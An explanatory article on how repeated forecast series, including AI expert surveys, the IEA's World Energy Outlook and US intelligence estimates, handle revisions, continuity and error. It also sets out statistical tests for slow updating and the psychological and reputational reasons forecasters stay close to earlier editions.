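# How repeated forecast series handle revision, continuity and admitted error

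## Forecast series, editions and revisions

A forecast series is a set of forecasts on one subject that the same body publishes repeatedly. Each published issue is an edition. Examples include expert surveys that researchers rerun every few years, annual outlooks for energy or technology, and intelligence estimates on the same foreign power. Readers can compare each edition with the one before, usually long before anyone knows the outcome, whereas they can check a one-off forecast only against what later happens. A revision is the change in the forecast of one event or quantity from one edition to the next, and it often becomes the news.

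### Three kinds of product

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a repeated survey run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It asks people who have published at leading AI venues when machines will manage particular tasks and jobs, and when they will manage all of them. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 edition, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors and received 2,778 responses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The paper on the first edition was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when AI will match people in all areas, lists the series among the major surveys and cites the 13-year shift between its 2022 and 2023 results.

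The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has published its World Energy Outlook every year since 1998, most recently in November 2026. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the outlook is mainly for policymakers and presents several scenarios side by side. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) ranks the outlook among the most influential annual guides to where the energy system is heading.

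A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal judgement that the US intelligence agencies issue on a security question. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for it. According to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, the council circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies work through the text, and the agency heads then consider it with the director. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. The finished estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Estimates have no set timetable. Executive branch officials usually request them, but some subjects recur, as Soviet strategic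 forces did during the Cold War. US officials based force plans and arms control positions on the figures in those estimates.

The term "forecast series" fits all three publications because readers use them to form a view of the future and compare each edition with the last. Two of the publishers reject the word "forecast" or a similar one. The IEA writes that none of its scenarios is a forecast, and a participant in the estimates process, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, maintains that "Estimates are not predictions of the future" but judgements about the likely course of events. AI Impacts does use the word "forecast", but wants readers to treat the survey's numbers as rough.

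### Events, horizons and conditions

The meaning of a change between editions depends on what the number refers to. A fixed-event forecast keeps the same target, such as the date of a named event or the value of some quantity in a named year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best humans without AI. The most bullish member of the team had earlier put even odds on this happening before 2029. By November 2026, every member thought it likely to happen in 2027. This change is a revision because the event stayed the same. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, describe the same pattern in economics, where forecasters predict a given year's growth every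 month from January of the year before to December of the year itself. The resulting 24 forecasts and 23 revisions give economists a long enough series to test whether one revision helps predict the next.

In a fixed-horizon forecast the target moves. Each edition gives the level ten years ahead, which is 2035 for an edition of 2025 and 2036 for the edition after it. A change in the published figure then mixes two things. Write F(t | s) for the forecast of year t in the edition of year s. The change in the ten-year figure is

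F(2036 | 2026) − F(2035 | 2025) = [F(2036 | 2026) − F(2036 | 2025)] + [F(2036 | 2025) − F(2035 | 2025)].

Suppose the 2025 edition of a forecast has 100 gigawatts of some technology in 2035 and 110 in 2036, and the next edition has 112 in 2036. The ten-year figure has risen by 12 gigawatts, from 100 to 112. The revision is the difference between the two forecasts for 2036, which is 2 gigawatts. The other 10 are growth that the 2025 edition already forecast. A reader who sees only the ten-year figures cannot separate the revision from the growth.

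The AI Impacts survey mixes both designs. Half of its respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half give the chance that it happens within a set period, such as 10, 20 or 40 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this second wording refers to different calendar years in each edition. A respondent whose beliefs did not change between the 2022 and 2023 editions should have given a slightly higher chance for "within ten years", because the window ended in 2033 instead of 2032. Similarly, someone who answers "twenty years" to the first type of question in two successive annual editions has pushed the date back by a year. Analysts therefore fit a probability curve to each person's answers and combine the curves before they compare editions.

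A forecast predicts what will happen, while a conditional projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. The IEA's scenarios for Japanese cars are conditional projections. Japan's fuel standards aim for new cars to use about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030, and the IEA assumes they will in both of its exploratory scenarios. After 2030, the Current Policies Scenario keeps new cars at about 4 litres because no law requires further improvement, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes that Japan keeps tightening its standards and reaches about 3 litres in 2050. The IEA predicts neither figure. It also annually revises its net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a 1.5C limit on warming. Because emissions have not fallen, each update starts from a worse position and has to allow a higher peak in temperature. The scenario can therefore change even when the agency's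 expectations of what governments will do have not.

Outlooks often present one conditional projection as the reference case, or baseline scenario, and the condition tends to be left out when the figure is repeated. In the summary at the top of Evans's article, for example, renewables are "set to become" the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, with no mention of a scenario. Dates for events can also be conditional. The 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues give assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development.

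### Four sources of a changed number

In a hypothetical survey, respondents estimate the year in which machines will translate novels as well as professional translators do. The headline year moves eight years earlier in the second edition and another eight years earlier in the third.

| | Edition 1 | Edition 2 | Edition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline year | 2050 | 2042 | 2034 |
| Change since the last edition | – | −8 years | −8 years |
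| of which new evidence | – | −1 | −10 |
| of which a new method | – | −4 | 0 |
| of which new respondents | – | −3 | 0 |
| of which a reworded question | – | 0 | +2 |

Opinion hardly moved before the second edition, although the headline row shows it moving at a steady pace. The headline changed mostly because the survey team had switched from the average answer to the median and had begun to invite people from technology firms, who expected faster progress. After an impressive new system came out, respondents to the third edition brought their dates forward by ten years. The headline shows only eight of those years because the team had changed "novels" to "novels and poetry", which is harder. Strictly, the two-year difference caused by the rewording is not a revision, since the forecasts are for a different event.

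Real forecast series change for the same reasons, and the changes can be large. Lifland and colleagues made their November 2026 update in response to new evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 AI Impacts survey and showed that a change of method alone can move a forecast. The survey team had put a 50 percent chance on machines beating people at every task by 2047, and on the full automation of every occupation by 2116. Adamczewski pooled the two questions and used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the team's mean, and got 2073 from the same answers. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice and regards the mean as reasonable too, so a publisher could switch between them in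 good faith and change the headline date.

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, a design known as a cross-section, so its results depend partly on who replies. In 2023 it widened the pool of invited authors from two publication venues to six, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Even with a stable pool, the mix of people who reply can shift. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did, but were only 84 percent as likely as the average invitee to reply. If they had replied at the average rate, the headline forecast would probably have been earlier. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, avoids much of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is based on a panel.

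The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same edition, in which the team randomly assigned people to a question about "every task" or one about all occupations. The answers are 69 years apart, which gives some idea of how much a careless change in wording between editions could shift a forecast.

An outlook can change the question it addresses by changing its list of scenarios. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in its 2020 edition and restored it in 2025. The agency says the scenario was worth revisiting once the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed, while Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 edition, attributes the return to pressure from the Trump administration. Several editions lack the scenario, so readers cannot follow it continuously.

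### Revision and error

A forecaster who gives an event a 60 percent chance, learns something new and moves to 80 has made no mistake, provided that 60 was reasonable on the earlier evidence, though readers easily take such a revision for an admission of error. Carbon Brief reports that the IEA's 2025 edition raised projected near-term coal use by around 6 percent and projected warming this century under stated policies from 2.4C to 2.5C. If governments had weakened their policies between editions, the lower warming figure could have been right for the previous year's policies.

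A series can also stay consistent from one edition to the next and still be wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, the October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes largely reinforced the conclusions of earlier intelligence products, and parts of it were significantly inaccurate. A reader who judged it by its agreement with those products would not have noticed the errors.

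Readers can identify a revision by comparing two editions of a forecast, but they can identify an error only once they know the outcome. If the forecast event may be decades away, they have only the revisions to judge by in the meantime. Conditional projections are even harder to assess. If a government repeals a policy that the projection assumed would continue, the gap between projection and outcome reflects the repeal as well as any fault in the model.

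### Continuity and lag

Continuity is how closely an edition matches the previous one in numbers, questions, method and wording. Lag is the gap between what a forecaster now believes and the latest published forecast. Suppose the last edition forecast an event for 2045 and the forecaster now expects it in 2035. The lag is ten years until the next edition appears. If the forecaster then publishes 2040 as a compromise, which is known as smoothing, the revision is five years and a lag of five years remains.

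Some lag is unavoidable when forecasts are published at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which opened on April 20, included a question about METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR added a new Anthropic model to the benchmark, so people who had already answered did so without that result.

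Readers have good reasons to want continuity. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year so that it can report how opinion has changed. Nobody could measure a 13-year shift by comparing two surveys that asked different things. A government that builds its forces over a decade, or negotiates a treaty, also needs figures that do not jump each time an analyst prefers a different method.

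Keeping the same questions and method makes a change of view easier to see, while keeping the same numbers can hide one, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The IEA called the Hormuz crisis of 2026 the largest energy shock in history, yet Evans reports that the main scenarios in that year's outlook changed little from the year before. The agency put a stronger response to the crisis, with a steeper decline for oil and gas, into a separate new case. That may well be correct, since the main scenarios rest on policies that governments have enacted or firmly developed, and governments take time to write new ones, but an agency reluctant to change the previous year's figures would publish the same thing.

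The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires US intelligence analysts to state how their major judgements match or depart from earlier published work. It also warns that analysis should not be "unduly constrained by previous judgments" when events call for a change. In recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, analysts should note any change but need not confirm that a judgement is the same as before. Changing a judgement in such a report therefore means writing an extra note and perhaps defending it, which an analyst can avoid by leaving the judgement as it was.

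## How to test whether a series updates too slowly

A long run of editions can show whether a forecaster is holding back, which a single edition that changes little cannot. If the forecaster reacts fully to news, each revision reflects only what has come to light since the last edition, so earlier revisions can't be used to predict it. If the forecaster reacts only partly, the rest of the reaction appears in later editions, and one revision helps predict the next. Economists have built two statistical tests on this difference and applied them mostly to forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates, which the same institutions publish every month or quarter.

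### Why good revisions are unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and knows that a report will come out before the next edition. A favourable report would raise the forecast to 80 percent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40. The 60 percent forecast makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the two reports are equally likely, because the average of 80 and 40 is 60. If the forecaster thinks a favourable report has a 75 percent chance, today's forecast should be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent.

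The same reasoning applies to any forecast of a fixed target. Write F(t) for the forecast in edition t, and E for the forecaster's expectation, meaning the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability. Then

F(t) = E[F(t+1)],

so the expected revision is zero. A forecaster who is sure that next year's figure will be higher already has the reason to raise this year's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

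The rule allows large and frequent revisions, and rises and falls need not be equally likely, as long as the average revision is zero. A forecaster who gives a bill a 90 percent chance of passing next week will probably move up ten points, to certainty, but the one-in-ten chance of falling ninety points balances the probable rise.

### Regressing each revision on the last

The economist Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this property into a test. Let r(t) be the revision in edition t of the forecast for one fixed target. The test fits a straight line to pairs of neighbouring revisions:

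r(t) = a + b·r(t−1) + u(t).

Here a is a constant, b is the slope, and u(t) is whatever the previous revision does not explain. Efficient revisions have a slope of zero. With a slope of 0.4, an upward revision of ten points is followed on average by another four points in the next edition, plus any steady drift, which the constant measures. With a negative slope, the forecaster tends to take back part of each change.

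Nordhaus called the property weak efficiency, because the test asks only whether forecasters have used the information in their own past forecasts. A forecaster could pass it and still ignore most of the public evidence. Forecasters still had trouble meeting this standard. When Nordhaus applied the test to macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already examined about 1,200 adjustments that four major forecasters and the consensus made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, as they would if they disliked large, rapid changes.

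The revisions must concern the same target, which rules out ten-year-ahead figures from successive editions because their target dates differ. The revisions must also cover periods that don't overlap, or the same news will count in both and produce a positive slope by itself. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, used monthly growth forecasts but measured each revision over three months, partly because some forecasters update only once a quarter.

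### What smoothing does to the slope

To put smoothing into an equation, write p(t) for the published figure, m(t) for the forecaster's current belief and λ (lambda) for the weight that the forecaster gives to the last edition, between 0 and 1:

p(t) = λp(t−1) + (1−λ)m(t).

The same equation held one edition earlier. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one gives

r(t) = λr(t−1) + (1−λ)e(t),

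where e(t) = m(t) − m(t−1) is the change in belief since the last edition. If the forecaster's private beliefs are efficient, earlier revisions do not help to predict e(t). The equation then has the same form as Nordhaus's regression, and the slope b equals λ.

For example, suppose a forecaster with λ = 0.6 has expected an event in 2045, and new evidence moves their belief to 2035, where it stays.

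| Edition | Forecaster's belief | Published year | Revision (years) | Remaining lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2045 | 2045 | – | 0 |
| First after the news | 2035 | 2041 | −4 | 6 |
| Second | 2035 | 2038.6 | −2.4 | 3.6 |
| Third | 2035 | 2037.16 | −1.44 | 2.16 |

After three editions the published date has moved 7.84 years, or 78 percent of the way. Each revision is 60 percent as large as the one before, although the forecaster learned nothing after the first. The third edition comes two years after the first if the series is annual, and six years after if it is a survey repeated every three years.

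A reader who knew λ could undo the smoothing. Rearranging the first equation gives m(t) = p(t−1) + r(t)/(1−λ), so a published revision of four years with λ = 0.6 implies a change of belief of 4/0.4 = 10 years. In practice, the reader must estimate λ from past editions and hope that it hasn't changed. Croushore (2024), in *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, examined a related inefficiency, in which professional forecasters fail to use all the available information about monetary policy. This inefficiency appears in past data, but Croushore found it difficult to exploit in real time.

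### Regressing the error on the revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, popularised a test that brings in the outcome. Nordhaus had proposed a version of it too, since an efficient forecaster's errors should be as unpredictable as the revisions. With y for the outcome, and the error defined as outcome minus forecast, the regression is

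y − p(t) = a + c·r(t) + v(t).

If the forecaster smooths, the part of the reaction that is still missing is proportional to the part already published. The smoothing equation gives

m(t) − p(t) = [λ/(1−λ)]·r(t).

The outcome differs from the belief m(t) only by an unpredictable amount, so the slope c equals λ/(1−λ). In the example, c is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which matches the table, where a revision of 4 years leaves a lag of 6 years and a revision of 2.4 years leaves a lag of 3.6. An analyst who has estimated c can calculate the weight as λ = c/(1+c).

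A positive slope means that forecasters tend to revise too little, so after an upward revision the outcome is usually higher still. A negative slope means that they tend to revise too much. If the slope is −0.8, the forecasts would have been more accurate if forecasters had made only a fifth of each revision.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. They found a slope of 1.2 for the average forecast of inflation over the next year, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.55. Across 13 variables, the average slope was close to 0.7, or a λ of about 0.41.

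The error test needs outcomes, so nobody can use it yet on a forecast for 2060. Even for past events, the analyst has to decide which version of the outcome to use, because statistical offices keep revising figures such as economic growth. Nordhaus's regression needs only the forecast's successive editions, which is why Dovern and colleagues preferred it for a study of many countries.

An analyst who also has the outcomes can catch faults that don't show up in the revisions alone. For example, a forecaster who ignores the evidence and shifts the forecast by a random amount in each edition would pass Nordhaus's test, because the shifts are unrelated to each other and the slope is zero. In the error test the slope would be −1, because the shifts are also unrelated to the outcome.

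### What economists have found

The Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's policymakers, show little sign of smoothing. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, ran the error test on forecasts made between 1975 and 2008 for growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation, from the current quarter to three quarters ahead. None of the 16 slopes was positive and statistically significant. Four were significantly negative, including −0.83 for growth three quarters ahead. In those four cases the staff had put too much weight on recent news, and smaller revisions would have produced smaller errors.

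Messina and colleagues then ran the same procedure on the Survey of Professional Forecasters over the same years. The median unemployment forecast showed smoothing, with significant slopes between 0.39 and 0.53, while the Fed staff's slopes for unemployment were all close to zero. The survey's consumer price forecasts showed the opposite pattern at the two shortest horizons, with slopes of about −0.9 and −1.05. They concluded that no single theory explains how forecasters use information.

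The Fed staff produce a single forecast from shared information, whereas the survey figure summarises forecasts from about 40 separate forecasters. This difference can affect the test result. Dovern and colleagues compared average and individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, using 188,639 forecasts from a monthly survey of banks and research institutes. In their main estimates, regressing each revision on the previous one gave a slope of about 0.40 for the average forecasts and 0.20 for the individual ones. The average forecasts also had the higher slope in 29 of the 31 countries they could compare separately.

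The average forecasts made the forecasters look much less attentive than they were. Dovern and colleagues estimated a single slope of 0.5 for the average forecasts across all horizons. If infrequent updating were the cause, that slope would mean that forecasters updated about every six months. But 80 to 90 percent of them changed their forecast at least once in any three months, though often only slightly.

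Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found a larger contrast with the error test. They assembled 20 series of forecasts, covering 16 economic and financial variables, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and a commercial survey of financial institutions. For the consensus, meaning the average of all forecasters, the slope was positive in 14 of the 20 series and significantly so in eight. When they pooled the individual forecasts, the slope was negative in 14 series and significantly so in nine. A selection from the professional forecasters' survey shows how far the two can diverge:

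| Variable | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.48 | −0.26 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.21 | −0.07 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.44 | −0.62 |

The consensus forecast of nominal GDP moved too little, while the typical individual forecast moved too much. Unemployment is an exception, since individual forecasts also moved too little. The authors concluded that neither short samples nor errors in the recorded forecasts could explain the negative individual slopes. They also tested for smoothing. Forecasters who keep their revisions small to protect their reputations should underreact even when forecasting the current quarter, but the slopes there were mostly negative.

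Fuhrer's *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, from the same year, reached the opposite conclusion about individuals. It used three surveys: the Survey of Professional Forecasters, its European counterpart, and a University of Michigan survey with more than 500,000 household responses. In all three, Fuhrer tested how people's revisions related to their own previous forecasts and to the previous median. Revisions depended heavily on the forecaster's own last figure, which Fuhrer interprets as a failure to give new information its full weight. Fuhrer also argues that the error test, which Bordalo and colleagues relied on, is a weak way to tell underreaction from overreaction.

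The disagreement may arise partly because the regressions measure different things. In earlier work on the professional survey, Fuhrer found that forecasters whose forecasts were above the consensus tended to lower them in the next round. Underreaction could explain this, but so could forecasters overreacting to private news and then correcting after they saw the published median. The evidence for slow adjustment is therefore much stronger for averages than for individual forecasters.

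### How averaging produces a positive slope

An average can move too slowly even if every person in it responds correctly. Suppose many forecasters start with the same date for an event, and the true date is ten years earlier. Each receives a different clue about this gap, equal to the true gap plus a random error. If the errors are typically as large as the gaps forecasters should expect, each forecaster should move half as far as their clue suggests. The errors cancel out across the group, so the average clue is ten years and the average forecast moves five. The remaining error is also five years, in the same direction as the revision, so the consensus slope in the error test is 1.

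Each forecaster in this example moves as far as their own evidence warrants, so their error cannot be predicted from their own revision and the individual slopes are zero. The average lags because each forecaster has only one clue and properly discounts it, while the group's clues combined would locate the date almost exactly. The forecasters catch up over the next few editions as they see each other's published figures or receive more clues, so the consensus revisions run in the same direction, as they would under smoothing.

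The average can lag even if each person overreacts. If they all move three-quarters of the way to their clues instead of half, the average moves 7.5 years and falls 2.5 years short. The consensus slope is then 2.5/7.5, or one third, while the individual slope is minus one third. The published version of *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, proves more generally that the consensus slope stays positive as long as the overreaction is small compared with the noise in each person's information.

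A positive slope in a survey's consensus forecast is therefore poor evidence that anyone is protecting an earlier forecast. An analyst who has the individual answers and can follow the same people between editions can also run the test on those answers. A survey that draws a fresh sample each time does not allow this. Its consensus may still be a poor guide to what the group's combined information implies, and readers may be right to expect it to move further. The remedy would be to pool the information better, not to urge respondents to be bolder.

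Conditional projections can also have a positive slope for reasons unrelated to reluctance to revise. A projection based on current policies excludes measures that governments have not yet adopted. If governments keep strengthening their policies, the figure will rise with each edition, and analysts may expect the rises. The rule that expected revisions are zero applies to what forecasters believe will happen, and they don't present these projections as their beliefs.

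### Noise and short series

Random variation between editions pushes the slope down and can hide real smoothing. Chang and colleagues treat a published forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's own judgement. If the forecast is all judgement, and the judgement varies at random around a fixed level, each revision removes the last edition's random element and adds a new one. The slope of one revision on the last is then −0.5, even though the forecaster has not overreacted to anything. They also give cases where the forecaster underreacts to news and the slope is still negative.

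Published slopes therefore need cautious reading. Chang and colleagues list average slopes of 0.40 for the US Department of Agriculture's corn forecasts and 0.21 for its soybean forecasts, against −0.41 for growth forecasts by a British research institute. Economists often describe positive slopes as smoothing and negative slopes as overreaction. According to Chang and colleagues, the sign alone does not justify either label, because different combinations of judgement and news can produce the same slope.

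Surveys that draw a new sample for each edition introduce such noise. Suppose the respondents' typical belief shifts by about five years between editions, and their answers follow the smoothing equation with λ = 0.6. If the change of respondents adds a sampling error of about two years to each headline date, the estimated slope falls from 0.6 to roughly zero, and the test misses the slow updating. Sampling error of that size is quite possible when opinions about a date differ by decades.

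The small number of editions is a more serious limit. The AI Impacts survey has had four editions, which give three revisions and only two pairs of neighbouring revisions. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the regression slope would not show whether the forecasters had updated too slowly. The direction of the revisions does not help much either, because if an efficient forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go up or down, all three will go the same way a quarter of the time.

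An annual series does better, but by less than its age suggests. When the true slope is zero, its estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The 29 annual editions of the World Energy Outlook from 1998 to 2026 would give 28 revisions and 27 pairs if they had all forecast the same quantity for the same year. The standard error would then be about 0.19, so an estimate would have to be nearly 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. An analyst would need about 20 pairs for a good chance of detecting λ = 0.6, and more than 80 for λ = 0.3. Estimates from short series also tend to be too low. With ten pairs and a true slope of 0.6, the average estimate would be about 0.3.

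Analysts can get more data by pooling many targets from the same series, such as 30 survey questions or the projections for several countries. Pooling adds less information than the number of forecasts suggests, because one piece of news can move them all together. Dovern and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for this, but still found that a single episode could dominate the results. When they included forecasts made in December 2008 for growth in 2009, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one of their estimated slopes for rich countries rose above 1. Taken literally, that would mean revisions grow without limit from one edition to the next. The researchers left those forecasts out.

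### Dates that slip without any error

Forecasts of when something will happen have a further complication, because the forecast date can move later even when the forecaster's beliefs about the future stay the same. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a constant 5 percent chance of happening each year. The median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is then about 13.5 years away, because 0.95 to the power of 13.5 is about one half. If the event has not happened a year later, the median is still 13.5 years away, so the date moves one year later in every annual edition until the event occurs.

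A forecaster can be right about the 5 percent throughout while the date slips from 2040 to 2041 to 2042, so the slip alone doesn't show that the forecaster is too optimistic or too slow to admit it. The earlier rule still holds for the average date, which is 20 years away under the same assumption. At the end of 2026, the average date is 2046. There is a 95 percent chance that the event does not happen in 2027, in which case the average becomes one year later, 2047. There is a 5 percent chance that it does happen in 2027, which is 19 years earlier than 2046. The expected change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19, which is zero.

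Readers see only the slips because the series normally ends, or drops the question, once the event has happened. The median is also misleading because the rule about expected revisions applies to averages and probabilities, not medians. A median date can drift in one direction even when the forecaster's probabilities are perfectly efficient.

The same belief looks different in other formats. The chance of the event within the next ten years stays at 40 percent in every edition. The chance that it will happen by the end of 2041 falls from 54 percent at the end of 2026 to 51 percent a year later if the event hasn't happened. The 5 percent chance of a jump to certainty offsets this small, very likely fall.

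If the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance, the date slips faster. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent a year. The median date is then about 8.4 years away. A year without the event is evidence for the lower rate, so the median date moves back by about two and a half years, although the forecaster has again made no mistake.

Steady slippage can mislead readers and distort the statistical test. Three successive revisions of one year look like a forecaster who barely moves towards the truth, and a regression line forced through zero gives them a slope of 1. If the yearly chance is fixed, including the constant a in the regression solves the problem by absorbing the steady drift. If the chance is uncertain, the drift changes over time, and an analyst has to estimate and subtract it first. When the forecaster has covered many such events,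 counting how many happened is a better check. Of 100 independent events with a 5 percent yearly chance, about five should occur in the first year. If none do, the forecaster probably set the chances too high, whether or not the published dates moved smoothly.

If the yearly chance of an event is constant, the median forecast date should move a year later for each year the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who publishes 2040 in two successive annual editions has therefore become more optimistic about the pace of progress, and one who moves the date a year earlier has shortened the median wait by two years.

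## Why forecasters stay close to their last edition

The statistical tests can show that a series moves too slowly but not why, because different causes can produce similar published numbers. Some forecasters respond weakly to news and honestly report a belief that has barely changed. Others change their minds but still publish something close to the old figure, which is called smoothing. Habits of mind mostly produce weak responses, while concern for reputation and lack of time mostly produce smoothing.

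### Weak responses to strong evidence

In a standard test of how people learn, an experimenter fills one bag with 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and a second bag with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, of which eight are red. Most people then put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70 to 80 percent. The correct figure is 97 percent, because each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of that bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so drawing four more red chips than blue gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

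In *Conservatism in human information processing* (first published in 1968), Edwards (2013) used the term conservatism for people's habit of changing their opinions in the right direction but not far enough. People need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. Edwards thought the main cause was that people read each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly. The team behind an annual outlook may be prone to the same error, because it has to combine a whole year of evidence.

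How far people revise also depends on the strength of the evidence. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism, the tendency to revise too little, stayed the same as people saw more data but was smaller when each item revealed less. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that this trend reverses when evidence is very weak. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about an event with even odds. People reacted too little when a signal should have moved them to 67 percent or more, and too much when it should have moved them to less than 60 percent. On the fitted curve, a signal that should move people to 90 percent moves them to about 83, and one that should move them to 51 percent moves them to about 52, as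 if it were twice as strong.

Betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and trading in options on the S&P 500 share index followed the same pattern. Nobody can observe the strength of each piece of news in those markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome to approximate it, because news is usually more informative about an outcome tomorrow than about one three months away. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and, on the whole, too little as it approached.

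Conservatism explains a weak response to one decisive development better than it explains a general slowness to revise. Most news about an event decades away is weak evidence, and people left to themselves tend to overreact to weak evidence.

### Committing to a number

A forecaster preparing a new edition has already published a number. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimates can shift towards a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect called anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people first saw a random number between 0 and 100, and their estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations leaned towards it. The last edition's figure is a more legitimate anchor because it summarises real evidence, but the forecaster also has to answer for having published it.

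Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested how committing to an estimate affects later revision. They asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000, and paid them for accuracy. Partway through, everyone received a useful hint that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average. By then, half had written down an estimate that the experimenter had seen, while the other half had looked at the bowl for about as long without writing anything.

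| | Wrote an estimate before the hint | Wrote nothing before the hint |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 28 | 26 |
| Final estimates within 300 of the hint | about 28% | about 54% |

The final estimates of people who had committed themselves were, on average, 512 peas further from the truth. About 82 percent of them could have improved their first estimate by moving it towards the hint, yet many hardly changed it.

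The experiment is small, and some people may have stuck to their first estimate because the experimenter had seen it. But in *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), Falk and Zimmermann again found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs less accurate, and concluded that an internal desire to be consistent explains the effect well. If so, a forecaster would want to stay consistent with the last edition even if nobody else remembered it.

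The extreme case is belief perseverance, in which people keep their first estimate even after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), looked for signs of it in a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Participants could update a forecast at any time, and some re-entered the same number. Forecasters who often did this tended to be less accurate. They may have been stubborn, or may have thought the old number was good enough.

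The best forecasters in the tournament also updated often and in small steps, while weaker forecasters tended to repeat their earlier forecasts or make rare, large revisions. Those who made small updates did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Small revisions in a series may therefore come from either a timid forecaster or a good one.

### Reputation

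A client who hires two forecasters without knowing which is better can infer the answer from the size of their revisions, long before the outcome. The better forecaster has good information from the start, so later evidence mostly confirms the early forecast and the revisions are small. The weaker one starts further from the truth and has to revise more. Foreseeing the client's inference, the weaker forecaster has a reason to publish only part of each change.

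Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, because able people have information worth acting on. Later the manager won't change the investments even when new information calls for it. Applied to a forecast series, the model predicts a first edition that overreacts to new information and later editions that react too little.

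Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested the reputational explanation, that forecasters trade some accuracy for the appearance of skill, and rejected it. If it were right, forecasts should lean towards the patterns typical of accurate forecasters. They leaned instead towards patterns typical of forecasters with large errors, which is easier to explain as poor judgement than as strategy. This counts against deliberate imitation of skill, but not against every concern for reputation. An agency may hold a figure steady to avoid awkward questions, without trying to imitate good forecasters.

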